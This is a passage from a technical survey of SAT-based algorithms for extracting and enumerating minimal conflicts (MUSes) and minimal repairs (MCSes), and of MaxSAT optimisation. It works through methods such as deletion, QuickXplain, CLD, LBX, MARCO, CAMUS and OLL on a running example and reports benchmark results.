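1. The call without C1 succeeds, with x, y and z all false, so the extractor keeps C1. Flipping x to true violates both C2 and C4, so this rotation gives nothing.
2. The call without C2 fails with the core {C1, C4, C5}, so C2 and C3 go.
3. The call without C4 succeeds, with x true and z false, so C4 stays. Flipping z violates only C5, so C5 stays as well.

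The result is again {C1, C4, C5}, but after three calls instead of five. The failed rotation in step 1 is typical of formulas with several conflicts. C1 is the only clause the two conflicts share, so while both are present, rotation has no other necessary clause to find. A formula with two conflicts that share no clauses has no necessary clauses at the start. So rotation can speed up deletion but cannot replace it.

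Belov, Lynce and Marques-Silva, in *Towards Efficient MUS Extraction* (2012), combined these techniques with a third. When the extractor tests M without c, it can add the statement that c is false, because any satisfying assignment would have to violate c. This gives the solver extra facts to start from, but its proof may then depend on them. When the extractor tests C2 in the running example, the added facts are that x is true and y is false. The solver can then derive a contradiction from C4, C5 and the added x, without using C1, but {C4, C5} is not a core of the original formula. When a proof uses the added facts, the extractor removes c but skips the refinement.

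On the great majority of industrial formulas studied by Belov and colleagues, rotation identified over 60% of the clauses in the final MUS. Once the input was known to be inconsistent, a single SAT call was often enough to find the whole MUS. In many cases rotation made extraction several orders of magnitude faster.

Rotation misses some necessary clauses, and the same study contains a six-clause formula on which it always misses at least one, whatever assignment it starts from. Belov and colleagues therefore tried a more thorough search. Allowing up to five assignments per clause found more necessary clauses but did not save time overall. Passing through assignments that violate two clauses was worse, and the extractor ran out of memory on 78 instances that it could otherwise solve. Rotation is useful because each step is much faster than a SAT call, and the more thorough versions lost much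 of that speed.

### Which MUS extractors did best

Belov and colleagues compared eleven extractors on 500 instances from the 2011 SAT Competition, which came from hardware and software verification, chip routing, bioinformatics and other applications. They first trimmed every instance with three SAT calls, then gave each extractor 20 minutes and 4 GB of memory per instance. The SAT4J library implements insertion, QuickXplain and deletion on the same solver, so its three rows give the fairest comparison of the basic methods.

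| Extractor | SAT calls, up to a constant factor | Instances solved, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion (SAT4J) | m × k | 158 |
| QuickXplain (SAT4J) | k + k log(m/k) | 429 |
| Deletion (SAT4J) | m | 453 |
| Deletion (reference version) | m | 454 |
| Deletion with refinement, added facts and rotation | m | 488 |

QuickXplain has the best bound of the three basic methods but solved fewer instances than deletion. Marques-Silva, Janota and Belov explain why in *Minimal Sets over Monotone Predicates in Boolean Formulae* (2013). Cores remove most of the irrelevant clauses early, so most of the clauses left to examine belong to the MUS, and in that case QuickXplain needs more calls than deletion. QuickXplain also allows only a restricted form of model rotation.

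Making fewer calls may not save time if each call is harder. Belov and colleagues also designed an insertion method that needs only about m calls. Each call asks for an assignment that violates at most one of the clauses still in question. If such an assignment exists, the clause it violates is necessary. Otherwise, the extractor can drop a clause. This method solved 228 instances, more than any other insertion method but about half as many as plain deletion. It probably solved fewer than deletion partly because the "at most one" constraint links clauses that may otherwise have little to do with one another.

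Marques-Silva, Janota and Belov then found a way to remove clauses in blocks that did work well in practice. Their progression algorithm tries to remove one clause, then two more, then four, and keeps doubling the block as long as the remaining clauses are inconsistent. When they become consistent, a binary search within the last block finds a necessary clause, and the block size returns to one. Its bound on the number of calls grows at the same rate as QuickXplain's, but if every clause belongs to the MUS, it needs only half as many calls. With an hour per instance on the 2011 competition formulas, progression did better overall than the enhanced deletion method in the last row of the table. It also did far better than QuickXplain, even after the researchers added refinement and rotation to QuickXplain. Deletion was still faster on some instances, and the researchers suggest running both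 deletion and progression.

### Growing a consistent set

The same three researchers showed that finding an MCS is, abstractly, the same problem as finding a MUS. In both cases the goal is a minimal set with a property (being a correction set for an MCS, being inconsistent for a MUS) that is never lost when clauses are added. An algorithm that relies only on this fact can search for either.

To find a repair, deletion starts by giving up every soft clause. It then tries them one at a time and puts back each one that is consistent with the clauses kept so far. This is the linear search of the previous section.

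```
S := empty set
for each soft clause c, in the chosen order:
    if S with c added is satisfiable:     (one SAT call)
        add c to S
return the soft clauses not in S
```

With the order C1 to C5, the search keeps C1 and C2. It rejects C3, because installing the program and its library y contradicts the ban on y. Then it keeps C4 and rejects C5 for the same reason, so the repair is {C3, C5}. In the reverse order, it keeps C5, C4, C3 and C2, which are all true if nothing is installed, and rejects only C1.

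The order acts as a preference ranking. The search rejects a clause only if it contradicts the higher-ranked clauses already kept, and never rejects a clause to keep lower-ranked ones, however many there are. Any MCS can be produced by putting its clauses last. The search then keeps all the other clauses, which are consistent together, and rejects each clause of the MCS because adding any one of them would bring the contradiction back. For example, the order C1, C3, C5, C2, C4 produces {C2, C4}, the unhelpful repair that deletes the dependencies. Using an arbitrary order, such as the order of the clauses in a file, therefore imposes preferences that nobody chose.

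Sorting the clauses by weight, heaviest first, does not guarantee a minimum-weight repair. With the original weights, the search happens to find one, {C3, C5}, with a total weight of 3. But if the weights of C3 and C5 are raised to 3 each and the others stay the same, C1 is still the heaviest clause, at 5, so the search keeps it and has to break both conflicts separately, for a total weight of 6. Giving up C1 would have given a repair of weight 5. The gap can be arbitrarily large. If a program needs 100 libraries, all of them banned, and the order puts the program first and its 100 dependencies next, the search lifts 100 bans when giving up the program would have been enough.

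A ranking and a set of weights lead to the same repair when each clause weighs more than all the lower-ranked clauses together, as with weights 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. In other cases, finding the repair that removes the least total weight means comparing combinations of clauses, which a MaxSAT solver does.

### CLD, FastDiag and LBX

Linear search ignores much of the information from a successful call. The assignment that satisfies S and c often satisfies many other clauses too, and the search could add all of them to S without testing them. Most faster methods therefore start by using the solver to find any assignment that satisfies the hard clauses. They put the soft clauses that this assignment satisfies into S and look for the repair among the remaining soft clauses, U.

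*On Computing Minimal Correction Subsets* (Marques-Silva, Heras and colleagues, 2013) introduced an algorithm called CLD, short for "clause D". It joins all the clauses of U with "or" into one clause D and tests whether D is consistent with S. If it is, the new assignment satisfies at least one clause of U, and the clauses it satisfies move from U to S. If it isn't, no clause of U can join S, so U is an MCS. CLD searches by repeating the single-call minimality test from the previous section.

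Suppose the first assignment in the running example has x false and both y and z true. It satisfies C2 and C4 and violates C1, C3 and C5, so D is (x or not y or not z). If the solver now returns the assignment with all three variables true, C1 joins S, and U becomes {C3, C5}. The new D, (not y or not z), contradicts C1, C2 and C4, so {C3, C5} is the repair. If the solver had instead returned the assignment with all three variables false for the first D, C3 and C5 would have joined S, and the repair would have been {C1}. With CLD, the repair therefore depends on which assignments the solver returns, and a user with preferences has less control than with linear search.

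Each satisfiable CLD call removes at least one clause from U, and the search ends at the first unsatisfiable call. If the smallest MCS has p clauses, CLD therefore needs at most m − p + 1 calls after the initial one.

FastDiag, which Alexander Felfernig, Monika Schubert and Christoph Zehentner published in 2012, is the counterpart of QuickXplain for repairs. It tries to restore clauses in blocks. In the running example, it might first remove C1 and C2 together. The other three clauses are consistent, so all three are kept permanently after one call. It then removes C1 alone. The remaining four clauses are consistent, so C2 is kept as well, and the repair is {C1} after two calls. Like QuickXplain, it saves the most calls when the answer is small compared with the formula.

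The literal-based extractor (LBX) by Mencía, Previti and Marques-Silva, in *Literal-Based MCS Extraction* (2015), tests literals instead of clauses. If adding the clause (a or b) would make S inconsistent, then S implies that a and b are both false. A clause belongs to the repair exactly when the final consistent set implies the negation of every literal in it, so LBX only needs to find which literals S implies are false.

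LBX starts from an initial assignment, as CLD does, and lists the literals that occur in U. For each literal, it checks whether S can be satisfied with that literal true. If so, the solver's assignment satisfies every clause of U that contains the literal, and LBX moves these clauses to S. If not, LBX records the literal's negation as a fact, which makes later solver calls easier. When the list is empty, the clauses left in U form an MCS.

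From the same starting point, with C1, C3 and C5 violated, the list is x, not y, not z. S allows x to be true, with y and z also true, so C1 moves to S. S allows neither y nor z to be false, so C3 and C5 form the repair. This took three calls after the initial one.

The initial assignment makes every literal in U false, so U cannot contain both a variable and its negation. LBX therefore needs at most one call per variable, plus the initial one. For a formula with 500,000 soft clauses over 50,000 variables, that is at most 50,001 calls, compared with 500,000 for linear search. If each round adds a CLD-style call, the bound grows with the smaller of the number of variables and the number of soft clauses. LBX also tests literals directly, so it doesn't need a selector variable for every soft clause.

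Mencía and colleagues list the bounds for the main methods. In the table, k is the size of the largest MCS, p is the size of the smallest, and n is the number of variables.

| Method | SAT calls, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Linear search | m |
| FastDiag | k + k log(m/k) |
| Progression | k log(1 + m/k) |
| CLD | m − p |
| LBX with the added call | the smaller of m and n |

Relaxation search, another method in their comparison, needs only one call, though it may be a long one, and the solver must be modified. The solver must decide the selector variables first, trying to switch each clause on before switching it off. It then drops a clause only when that clause cannot be satisfied together with those already kept, so the resulting repair is minimal.

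### Which MCS extractors did best

Mencía and colleagues ran four extractors with 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per instance. The extractors were CLD, relaxation search, LBX and CMP, a 2014 method that builds the repair from necessary clauses. They used 866 instances from the paper that introduced CLD, 295 from the 2011 competition for MUS extractors, and a new set of 179 hard ones.

| Extractor | 2013 set (866) | 2011 competition (295) | Hard set (179) |
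|---|---|---|---|
| CLD | 812 | 271 | 70 |
| Relaxation search | 826 | 258 | 75 |
| CMP | 844 | 292 | 103 |
| LBX | 846 | 293 | 138 |
| Best of the four on each instance | 848 | 294 | 145 |

On the first two sets, all four methods solved at least 87% of the instances, and LBX solved only three more than CMP in total. The methods differ much more on the hard set, but its percentages are weak evidence about hard formulas in general. The set contains instances on which CMP or LBX had needed more than 90 seconds, and it excludes those on which neither could finish even one SAT call, where none of these methods can help.

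A larger test from the same year, covering 1,343 industrial and structured instances and again allowing 30 minutes for each, gives a better idea of the usual case. CLD, relaxation search and a new variant of CLD each found a repair almost instantly on more than 1,200 instances, and all three failed on about 20. The variant solved 17 more instances than CLD and five more than relaxation search. It replaced the long clause D with a short one made of selector variables. About 90% of the successful calls also ran into no conflict, so the solver was mostly repeating the same sequence of decisions, and the variant skipped the part that had not changed.

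So by 2015 finding some minimal repair was quick for most of the industrial formulas that researchers used as tests, but finding a good one was a separate problem. Mencía and colleagues tried to approximate the lightest repair, the one whose removed clauses have the smallest total weight. They extracted many repairs with LBX, satisfying the heaviest clauses first and abandoning any repair that already weighed more than the best one so far. They tested this on 223 instances from the 2014 MaxSAT Evaluation. On 178 of them, the best repair LBX found in one minute was lighter than the best the leading exact solver found in 30 minutes. The two weighed the same on 11 instances, and LBX's was heavier on 34. The researchers had chosen instances on which exact solvers were slow or failed, so the result does not carry over to easier formulas, and LBX did not prove that its repairs were the lightest.

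### Using repairs to find a conflict

Fast repair extraction also led to a new way of finding a MUS. The method takes any MCS, keeps one of its clauses and removes the others from the formula. The formula is still inconsistent, because putting back any clause of a minimal repair restores the contradiction. The kept clause is now necessary for the inconsistency, because every conflict shares at least one clause with every repair and this is the only one left from this repair.

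In the running example, suppose the search finds the MCS {C2, C4}, keeps C2 and discards C4. The only remaining MUS is then {C1, C2, C3}. The next two repairs, {C1} and {C3}, identify its other two clauses. These three clauses are inconsistent by themselves, so the search removes C5 and ends. One repair can thus both remove many clauses and identify a necessary one, whereas a deletion test does one or the other.

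In 2015, MCS-MUS, an extractor that works this way and also uses model rotation, ran on 324 instances with a one-hour limit for each. In its best configuration it solved six more than the next best basic extractor and was noticeably faster. MUSer, a deletion-based extractor, did very poorly with the SAT solver MiniSat and much better with Glucose. Because the choice of solver also affects the results, a lead of six instances is weak evidence that one extraction algorithm is better than another.

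### What extractors use now

These experiments are more than ten years old, and the underlying solvers have changed since, but the basic methods are still in use. In 2018, *Boosting MCSes Enumeration* still listed CMP, LBX and a 2016 successor among the most efficient ways to find a single repair. The Python toolkit PySAT includes an MCS extractor that combines linear search with CLD calls. For conflicts, *An ASP-Based Framework for MUSes* (2025) describes a common scheme for listing MUSes, in which a program picks an inconsistent subset and passes it to a single-MUS extractor. The extractor cited there dates from 2012.

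Ijima and Yawata (2026), in *Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration*, also call deletion the main approach, and they add a neural network to it. Their system, HyMUSE, is meant for problems in which each consistency check is slow, for instance because it involves a complex simulation. Given the conflicts and repairs found so far, the network deletes constraints one at a time, without any checks, until it proposes a candidate MUS. If the candidate is consistent, the system restores the deleted constraints in reverse order until the set is inconsistent again. Ordinary deletion then reduces the result to a true MUS.

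Ijima and Yawata trained the network by reinforcement learning to use few checks, and the system found more MUSes than conventional methods did with the same number of checks. A bad prediction by the network leads to extra checks but cannot produce a wrong answer, because the final deletion pass tests every remaining clause.

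## How are all conflicts and repairs listed, and when is that impossible?

Running an extractor twice on the same formula may return the same conflict or repair, so a program that lists them all must exclude those it has already found and detect when none are left. The best-known algorithms are CAMUS, which lists all the repairs before it produces any conflict, and MARCO, which finds both as it runs. Neither can finish in practice if there are billions to list.

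### CAMUS

Mark Liffiton and Karem Sakallah published CAMUS in 2008. Its first phase lists every MCS in order of size. The program uses selector variables and a solver to find assignments that switch off at most one clause, then at most two, and so on. After finding each MCS, it adds a rule that at least one clause of that MCS must stay on, which excludes the MCS and every set that contains it. In the running example, the limit of one gives {C1} and the limit of two gives the other four MCSes. No assignment then satisfies all five rules, whatever the limit, so the first phase ends. The second phase computes the minimal hitting sets of the five MCSes, which are the two MUSes.

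CAMUS stalls when there are too many MCSes, because it must find all of them before it produces any MUS. The formula made of 20 separate triples has only 20 MUSes, but CAMUS would have to list about 3.5 billion MCSes before reporting the first MUS.

One variant avoids this by giving up completeness. When it finds an MCS, it permanently deletes some of that MCS's clauses from the formula. If it finds {C2, C4} and deletes C4, the remaining MCSes are {C1}, {C2} and {C3}, and their only minimal hitting set is {C1, C2, C3}. This set is an MUS of the original formula, but the variant never finds the MUS {C1, C4, C5}.

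The second phase can also be slow. Kabir and Meel (2025), in *A Simple and Effective ASP-Based Tool for Enumerating Minimal Hitting Sets*, tested six programs on 3,014 collections of sets from data mining, biology, circuit diagnosis and other fields, with 1,000 seconds for each. Their own program listed every minimal hitting set for 1,948 collections, and the next best, Hitman, did so for 1,846. Kabir and Meel's program finished 87% of the collections whose sets averaged 10 to 100 elements, but only 32% of those whose sets averaged 100 to 1,000.

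An earlier algorithm, DAA (2005), can find MUSes before the list of MCSes is complete. After each new MCS, it computes all the minimal hitting sets of the MCSes found so far and tests each one for consistency. An inconsistent hitting set is a MUS, and a consistent one is a starting point for finding another MCS. But the number of hitting sets can grow exponentially at any step, so DAA may run out of memory early.

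### MARCO

In 2013, two groups independently published the algorithm now called MARCO. It keeps a second formula, the map, with one variable for each soft clause, so each assignment to these variables represents a subset of the soft clauses. The map excludes every subset already known to be consistent or inconsistent. MARCO repeatedly uses a SAT solver to find a subset that the map still allows, called a seed.

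```
map := no rules
while the map still allows some subset:
    seed := an allowed subset to which no clause can be added
    if seed is satisfiable:
        report the clauses outside seed as an MCS
        add the rule "include at least one of those clauses"
    else:
        shrink seed to a MUS and report it
        add the rule "do not include all clauses of this MUS"
```

The first kind of rule excludes all subsets of a consistent set, since they must also be consistent. The second excludes all supersets of a MUS, since they must be inconsistent. The five clauses of the running example have 32 subsets, and MARCO can classify all of them as consistent or inconsistent in seven steps.

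| Step | Seed | Result | Rule added to the map | Subsets left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C1, C2, C3, C4, C5 | inconsistent, shrinks to the MUS {C1, C4, C5} | not all of C1, C4, C5 | 28 |
| 2 | C1, C2, C3, C4 | inconsistent, shrinks to the MUS {C1, C2, C3} | not all of C1, C2, C3 | 25 |
| 3 | C2, C3, C4, C5 | consistent, MCS {C1} | C1 | 9 |
| 4 | C1, C3, C5 | consistent, MCS {C2, C4} | C2 or C4 | 5 |
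| 5 | C1, C3, C4 | consistent, MCS {C2, C5} | C2 or C5 | 3 |
| 6 | C1, C2, C5 | consistent, MCS {C3, C4} | C3 or C4 | 1 |
| 7 | C1, C2, C4 | consistent, MCS {C3, C5} | C3 or C5 | 0 |

The map is now unsatisfiable, which proves that both lists are complete. Each step finds a new MUS or a new MCS, so the number of steps equals the combined length of the two lists.

The basic version of MARCO accepts any allowed subset as a seed and must grow the consistent ones into MSSes. The version above uses only maximal allowed subsets as seeds, so its consistent seeds are already MSSes. Adding a clause to such a seed gives a subset that the map excludes. This larger subset can't lie inside a known consistent set, because the seed would then lie inside it too and the map would have excluded the seed. So it must contain a known MUS, which makes it inconsistent.

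Large seeds are also more likely to be inconsistent, so MUSes tend to appear early. The first seed is the whole formula, so finding the first MUS takes no longer than it would with a single-MUS extractor. Later MUSes can be quicker to find because MARCO gives the extractor information from earlier results. For example, once MARCO has found the MCS {C1}, the extractor can use the fact that C1 belongs to every MUS.

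On the 20 triples, MARCO finds all 20 MUSes in its first 20 steps. Each new seed leaves out one clause from every triple already found, so the seeds are inconsistent until all 20 triples have been found. But MARCO can't confirm that the list of MUSes is complete until it has also gone through about 3.5 billion MSSes and the map is empty.

Liffiton and colleagues compared these algorithms on 300 industrial instances with 70 to 16 million clauses, allowing an hour and 3 GB of memory for each. No algorithm produced complete lists for more than 30 of them. On the instances where complete lists could be produced, CAMUS was usually the fastest.

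MARCO did better than the other methods at producing partial lists. It found at least two MUSes on 235 instances and more than 100 on 137, while the next best method, the incomplete variant of CAMUS, did so on 58 and 28. However, CAMUS or its variant found more MUSes than MARCO on about 20 instances. When the first phase of CAMUS ends quickly, the second can print MUSes much faster than MARCO can shrink seeds. On some instances, CAMUS printed millions before MARCO had found its first MUS.

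Later programs kept the map but chose seeds differently. ReMUS, from 2018, looks for its next seed between the MUS it just found and the seed that MUS came from. These smaller seeds take less work to shrink.

### Repairs in order of size

A MaxSAT solver can also list repairs. If all clauses have equal weight, it returns an MCS with the fewest clauses. The program then blocks that MCS and reruns the solver, repeating until no repair is left. The solver finds the smallest repairs first, so a list that stops early still contains them.

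In *MaxSAT-Based MCS Enumeration*, Morgado, Liffiton and Marques-Silva ran several versions of this method for up to an hour per instance. Their best version completed the following lists.

| Source of the instances | Instances | Complete lists of MCSes |
|---|---|---|
| Verification of digital hardware designs | 145 | 145 (100%) |
| Industrial MaxSAT, unweighted | 1,090 | 335 (31%) |
| Industrial MaxSAT, weighted | 233 | 5 (2%) |
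| SMT-LIB, a library of constraints that can include arithmetic | 808 | 260 (32%) |

So whether a complete list is feasible depends heavily on where the formula comes from. The weights do not explain the 2% for weighted instances, because the programs ignored them. Weights do not affect which sets are MCSes, so a program can list the MCSes and then sort them by weight. The SMT-LIB figure probably makes complete listing look more feasible than it is, since the researchers had picked the instances on which one of their solvers found a first MaxSAT solution fastest.

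FLINT, the 2018 program by Narodytska and colleagues, lists conflicts as well as repairs. In each round, it finds cores and allows one more clause of each core to fail, until the formula becomes satisfiable. It then lists the repairs of the size this permits and blocks them, which makes the formula inconsistent again and starts the next round. It also extracts MUSes from the cores as it goes.

Because FLINT finds repairs in order of size, it can often recognise a new one without a SAT call. Suppose it has already found {C1} in the running example, and the solver now returns the assignment with x true and y and z false, which violates C2 and C4. Making y true violates C3 and C4 instead. {C3, C4} also has two clauses and does not contain {C1}, the only smaller MCS, so it is minimal. Changing z in each of these two assignments gives {C2, C5} and {C3, C5}, so one SAT call has produced four repairs.

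Narodytska and colleagues tested FLINT on 295 industrial instances, with a one-hour limit for each. It found more MCSes than MARCO on 166 instances and fewer on 54. It also found more MUSes than MARCO on 143 instances and fewer on 97, but MCSMUS, a specialised MUS program, found more MUSes than FLINT on 171 instances and fewer on 85. On 32 instances FLINT did not finish its first round of relaxation. The MCSes it found had five clauses on average and usually fewer than ten, so individual repairs were short even when there were far too many to list.

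### Reusing earlier answers

MCSes of the same formula tend to share many clauses, so a program that lists them makes many similar SAT calls. In *Improving MCS Enumeration via Caching*, Previti, Mencía and colleagues therefore store every core the solver returns. Before testing whether a clause can be added to the set kept so far, their program checks whether the enlarged set would contain a stored core. If so, the clause belongs in the repair and the program skips the SAT call.

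In the running example, suppose the program has kept C1, C2 and C4. It tries to add C3 and then C5, but both solver calls fail and return the cores {C1, C2, C3} and {C1, C4, C5}, so the first repair is {C3, C5}. For the next repair, the program has kept C1, C2 and C5. Adding either C3 or C4 would complete a stored core, so it finds the repair {C3, C4} without calling the solver on either one.

Previti and colleagues tested this on 811 instances, allowing 30 minutes for each. With few exceptions, the program found more MCSes with the cache than without it, and on many instances the cache identified over 90% of the clauses in the repairs. The exceptions seem to come from very large cores, some with as many as 200,000 clauses, which slowed the lookups.

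In *Rotation Based MSS/MCS Enumeration*, Bendík and Černá (2020) present RIME, a program that builds new consistent sets from known MSSes. It takes an MSS, puts back one removed clause, and chooses a literal of that clause to make true. It then drops every clause of the MSS that contains the opposite literal. The new set is always satisfiable, because an assignment that satisfies the MSS will satisfy every clause in the new set once the chosen literal is made true.

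For example, the MSS {C1, C2, C4} leaves out C3, which is (not y). Adding C3 and dropping C2, the only clause that contains y, gives {C1, C3, C4}, which is another MSS. In general, more clauses may have to be added to make the result maximal. Unlike FLINT's shortcut, the method does not depend on finding repairs in order of size.

On 383 industrial instances, RIME found 88% of its consistent seeds this way, without a SAT call. Bendík and Černá compared its speed with that of three other programs on the 116 instances where all four found at least 10,000 MSSes within an hour.

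| Program | Median time to the 10,000th MSS | SAT calls per MSS |
|---|---|---|
| RIME | 101 seconds | 1.18 |
| MCSLS (repeated single-MCS extraction) | 290 seconds | 5.8 |
| FLINT | 434 seconds | not measured |
| MARCO | 1,062 seconds | 10.15 |

The gain in speed did little to help the programs finish their lists. All four programs finished on only 31 of the 383 instances, and on six instances none found even one MSS. A program that is ten times faster can list ten times as many entries in the same time, but this makes no practical difference to finishing a list with billions of entries.

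### Answer-set programming and counting

Answer-set programming expresses a search problem as logical rules and leaves the search to a general solver, whose solutions are called answer sets. MUS-ASP, the system in *An ASP-Based Framework for MUSes*, uses rules that select some of the formula's clauses and require every assignment to violate at least one selected clause. The answer sets are therefore the cores, and those with a minimal selection of clauses are the MUSes.

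Additional rules remove selections that can't be MUSes. One rule says that if a MUS has a clause containing x, it must also have one containing (not x). Otherwise, making x true would satisfy the first clause without making any other clause harder to satisfy, so the first clause would not be needed for the conflict. Another rule allows only clauses from the same connected part of the formula, since a MUS never spans two parts that do not interact. On one set of benchmarks, these rules increased the number of instances for which MUS-ASP listed all MUSes from 303 to more than 900.

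With an hour per instance, MUS-ASP found more MUSes than MARCO on 555 instances and fewer on 86. But the test set included randomly generated formulas and graph-colouring problems as well as industrial instances, and MUS-ASP did worse as formulas grew. On 85 instances it found no MUS although MARCO found at least one. The researchers therefore propose a hybrid that uses MUS-ASP below 5,000 clauses and an older program above that. The hybrid had only two such failures. The older methods are therefore still the ones to use for the largest industrial formulas.

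Some users only need to know how many conflicts there are, for example to measure how inconsistent a specification is. CountMUST, from 2021, computes the exact number of MUSes without listing them. Surprisingly, MUS-ASP solved more benchmark instances by listing every MUS. It obtained the exact count for 925, including all 887 that CountMUST solved, while UNIMUS, an older enumerator, counted the MUSes in 545. Listing can only do better where the lists are short enough to print. AMUSIC, from 2020, estimates the number to within a chosen margin of error, but it must solve problems at the third level of the polynomial hierarchy and does not scale.

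The number of MUSes is a poor guide to how many soft clauses must be deleted to repair the set. Deleting one soft clause resolves a thousand MUSes if they all contain it, while 20 MUSes, no two of which share a soft clause, require 20 deletions.

### Guidance from neural networks

HyMUSE (Ijima and Yawata, 2026) uses a neural network that can propose constraints to add to a consistent seed or delete from an inconsistent one. The network's input is a hypergraph, a graph in which one link can join any number of points. Each point is a constraint, and each MUS or MCS found so far is a link. The system therefore doesn't need access to the variables inside the constraints, unlike earlier neural methods for this task.

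Ijima and Yawata trained the network with MARCO on random formulas of 5 to 20 variables, then tested it with a limit of 10,000 consistency checks per instance. On formulas like those in training, MARCO found 1.79 times as many MUSes and MSSes with the network as without it. On random formulas with 20 to 40 variables, the average rose from 54 subsets to 131, a ratio of 2.46. The ratio was 2.32 on graph colouring and 1.30 on SMT-LIB problems, some of which cannot be translated into clauses.

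Choosing better seeds can help more than adding the network. On the small formulas, ReMUS without any network found 3.29 times as many subsets as plain MARCO, and adding the MARCO-trained network reduced its output by a quarter. A network trained with ReMUS also made ReMUS worse on the small formulas, but on the larger random formulas it raised the output from 2.00 to 3.01 times that of plain MARCO, the best result there.

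These figures count checks and leave out the network's running time. Each call to the network saved 0.8 to 0.9 of a check on average on the random formulas, and about a quarter of a check on the SMT-LIB problems. The network therefore saves time only if a call takes less time than the checks it avoids. That is plausible when a check runs a long simulation, but unlikely when it is a SAT call that takes a fraction of a millisecond. Ijima and Yawata did not test formulas with millions of clauses, so there is no evidence yet that the method helps with those.

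### When the list is too long

Most users of large formulas have to work with a partial list, and a partial list of repairs is more useful than a partial list of conflicts. Removing any one MCS restores consistency, even if the others are unknown, but resolving only the known conflicts may not. If a program has found only {C1, C4, C5}, removing C5 resolves that conflict, but {C1, C2, C3} remains.

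In some applications, though, each conflict is useful by itself. Hardware verifiers often check a simplified model of a circuit, which can raise false alarms. Each MUS of a false alarm shows why the alarm cannot happen in the real circuit and rules out a class of similar alarms. Morgado and colleagues report that using all the MUSes made one such verifier 10 to 10,000 times faster than it was with other ways of refining the model. A verifier that runs out of time can still use the MUSes it has already found.

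The first repairs a program finds may not be typical or good, since they depend on which seeds the solver happens to return. Listing repairs by size gives the smallest first. Users can also restrict the search. For example, Kabir and Meel's program lets them fix the size of the answers or specify elements that every answer must contain. Given a complete list of conflicts, the program would then return only repairs of that size, or only repairs that give up the specified clauses.

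If the user can rank or weight the clauses in advance, a program can compute the preferred repair without listing all the repairs.

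## How does a MaxSAT solver find the cheapest repair?

Once the clauses have weights, a solver needs to find only one repair, but it must also prove that no other repair has a lower weight, meaning the total weight of the soft clauses it violates. The weight of any known repair is an upper bound on the minimum. The solver gets a lower bound by showing that every assignment violates soft clauses of at least a certain total weight. When the two bounds are equal, the known repair has the minimum weight.

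Justus, Berg and colleagues, in *Revising the Implicit Hitting Set Solver MaxHS*, list four exact approaches. Solution-improving search lowers the upper bound. Core-guided search and implicit hitting set solvers raise the lower bound. Branch and bound compares the two bounds throughout a single search. Below, b1 to b5 are variables that are true when the clauses C1 to C5 of the running example fail. Counting true as 1 and false as 0, the cost of an assignment is

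$$5b_1 + 3b_2 + b_3 + 3b_4 + 2b_5.$$

### Solution-improving search

The simplest method finds any solution, then keeps looking for a cheaper one until none exists. It might proceed as follows on the running example.

1. With no limit on the cost, the SAT solver returns the assignment with x, y and z all false, which costs 5.
2. With a limit of 4, it returns x and y true and z false, which costs 4.
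3. With a limit of 3, it returns all three true, which costs 3.
4. With a limit of 2, the formula is unsatisfiable, so 3 is the lowest cost.

A SAT solver accepts only clauses, so the program must translate each limit on the total weight of failed soft clauses into clauses. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (Vandesande, Coll and Bogaerts, 2025) describes one translation that uses a decision diagram. The diagram goes through the soft clauses one at a time, records how much of the limit remains, and merges remaining limits that allow the same choices. If only C2 and C4 remain, with weight 3 each, then remaining limits of 3, 4 and 5 all allow at most one of them to fail, so one node can represent all three. The diagram stays fairly small when the weights are equal, but thousands of very different weights can make it enormous.

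*Unifying SAT-Based Approaches to Maximum Satisfiability Solving* (Ihalainen, Berg and Järvisalo, 2024) describes three alternatives to solution-improving search, which starts with a high limit and lowers it. One starts at 0 and raises the limit until a solution appears, and another is the binary search described earlier. The third, progression, tries limits of 0, 1, 3, 7 and so on, then switches to binary search after the first success. It suits formulas whose cheapest repair has a low cost relative to the total weight. Solution-improving search is still the most widely used of these methods, and it has the advantage that every call except the last produces a usable repair.

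### Core-guided search

Fu and Malik (2006) introduced the core-guided approach for soft clauses of equal weight in *On solving the partial MAX-SAT problem*. Their algorithm first tries to satisfy every soft clause. If it can't, the SAT solver returns a core, which contains at least one soft clause that must be violated. The algorithm adds a fresh variable to each soft clause in the core, so that setting the variable to true satisfies the clause. It also adds a hard constraint that exactly one of the new variables is true, which lets the next call ignore one of these clauses, and adds 1 to its count of soft clauses that must be violated. It repeats this until a call succeeds.

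When cores overlap, the clauses they share get more than one extra variable. In *Improving SAT-Based Weighted MaxSAT Solvers*, Ansótegui, Bonet and colleagues give the example of five pigeons and a hole with room for one. Suppose the first three cores are pigeons 1 and 2, pigeons 3 and 4, and pigeons 1 to 4. The clauses for the first four pigeons now have two extra variables each, and there are eight ways to satisfy them, although only four choices of which pigeon gets the hole. The solver may have to rule out all eight before it can show that the fifth pigeon doesn't fit. Ansótegui and colleagues added clauses that exclude the duplicates.

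Many later solvers use a method called OLL, which leaves the clauses as they are and counts failures instead. It also handles weights. After finding a core, OLL does three things:

- it adds the smallest weight in the core to the lower bound;
- it subtracts that amount from the weight of every clause in the core (this is weight splitting);
- it adds a counter for the core, with a penalty of the same amount for each failure after the first.

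A clause whose remaining weight is zero can fail for free in later calls, as long as no counter reports a second failure.

| Call | Result | Lower bound | Remaining weights of C1 to C5 | New penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | core {C1, C2, C3}, smallest weight 1 | 1 | 4, 2, 0, 3, 2 | 1 for each failure after the first among C1, C2, C3 |
| 2 | core {C1, C4, C5}, smallest remaining weight 2 | 3 | 2, 2, 0, 1, 0 | 2 for each failure after the first among C1, C4, C5 |
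| 3 | satisfiable, with x, y and z all true | 3 | unchanged | none |

The first core contains C3, which has weight 1, so it proves only that any repair has a total weight of at least 1. The second core contains C1, whose remaining weight is 4, and C5, whose weight is 2, so it raises this lower bound by 2, to 3. In the third call C3 and C5 can each fail without penalty, and the repair is {C3, C5}.

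To see why the answer is optimal, let d2 be true when at least two of C1, C2 and C3 fail, and d3 when all three do. At least one of them always fails, so b1 + b2 + b3 = 1 + d2 + d3. Define e2 and e3 in the same way for C1, C4 and C5. Substituting both equations into the original cost gives

$$3 + 2b_1 + 2b_2 + b_4 + d_2 + d_3 + 2e_2 + 2e_3.$$

For every assignment, this formula equals the original cost. For example, when all three variables are false, only C1 fails, and the formula gives 3 + 2 = 5. No term can be negative, so no assignment costs less than 3. The third call found an assignment in which every term after the 3 is zero, so 3 is the minimum cost.

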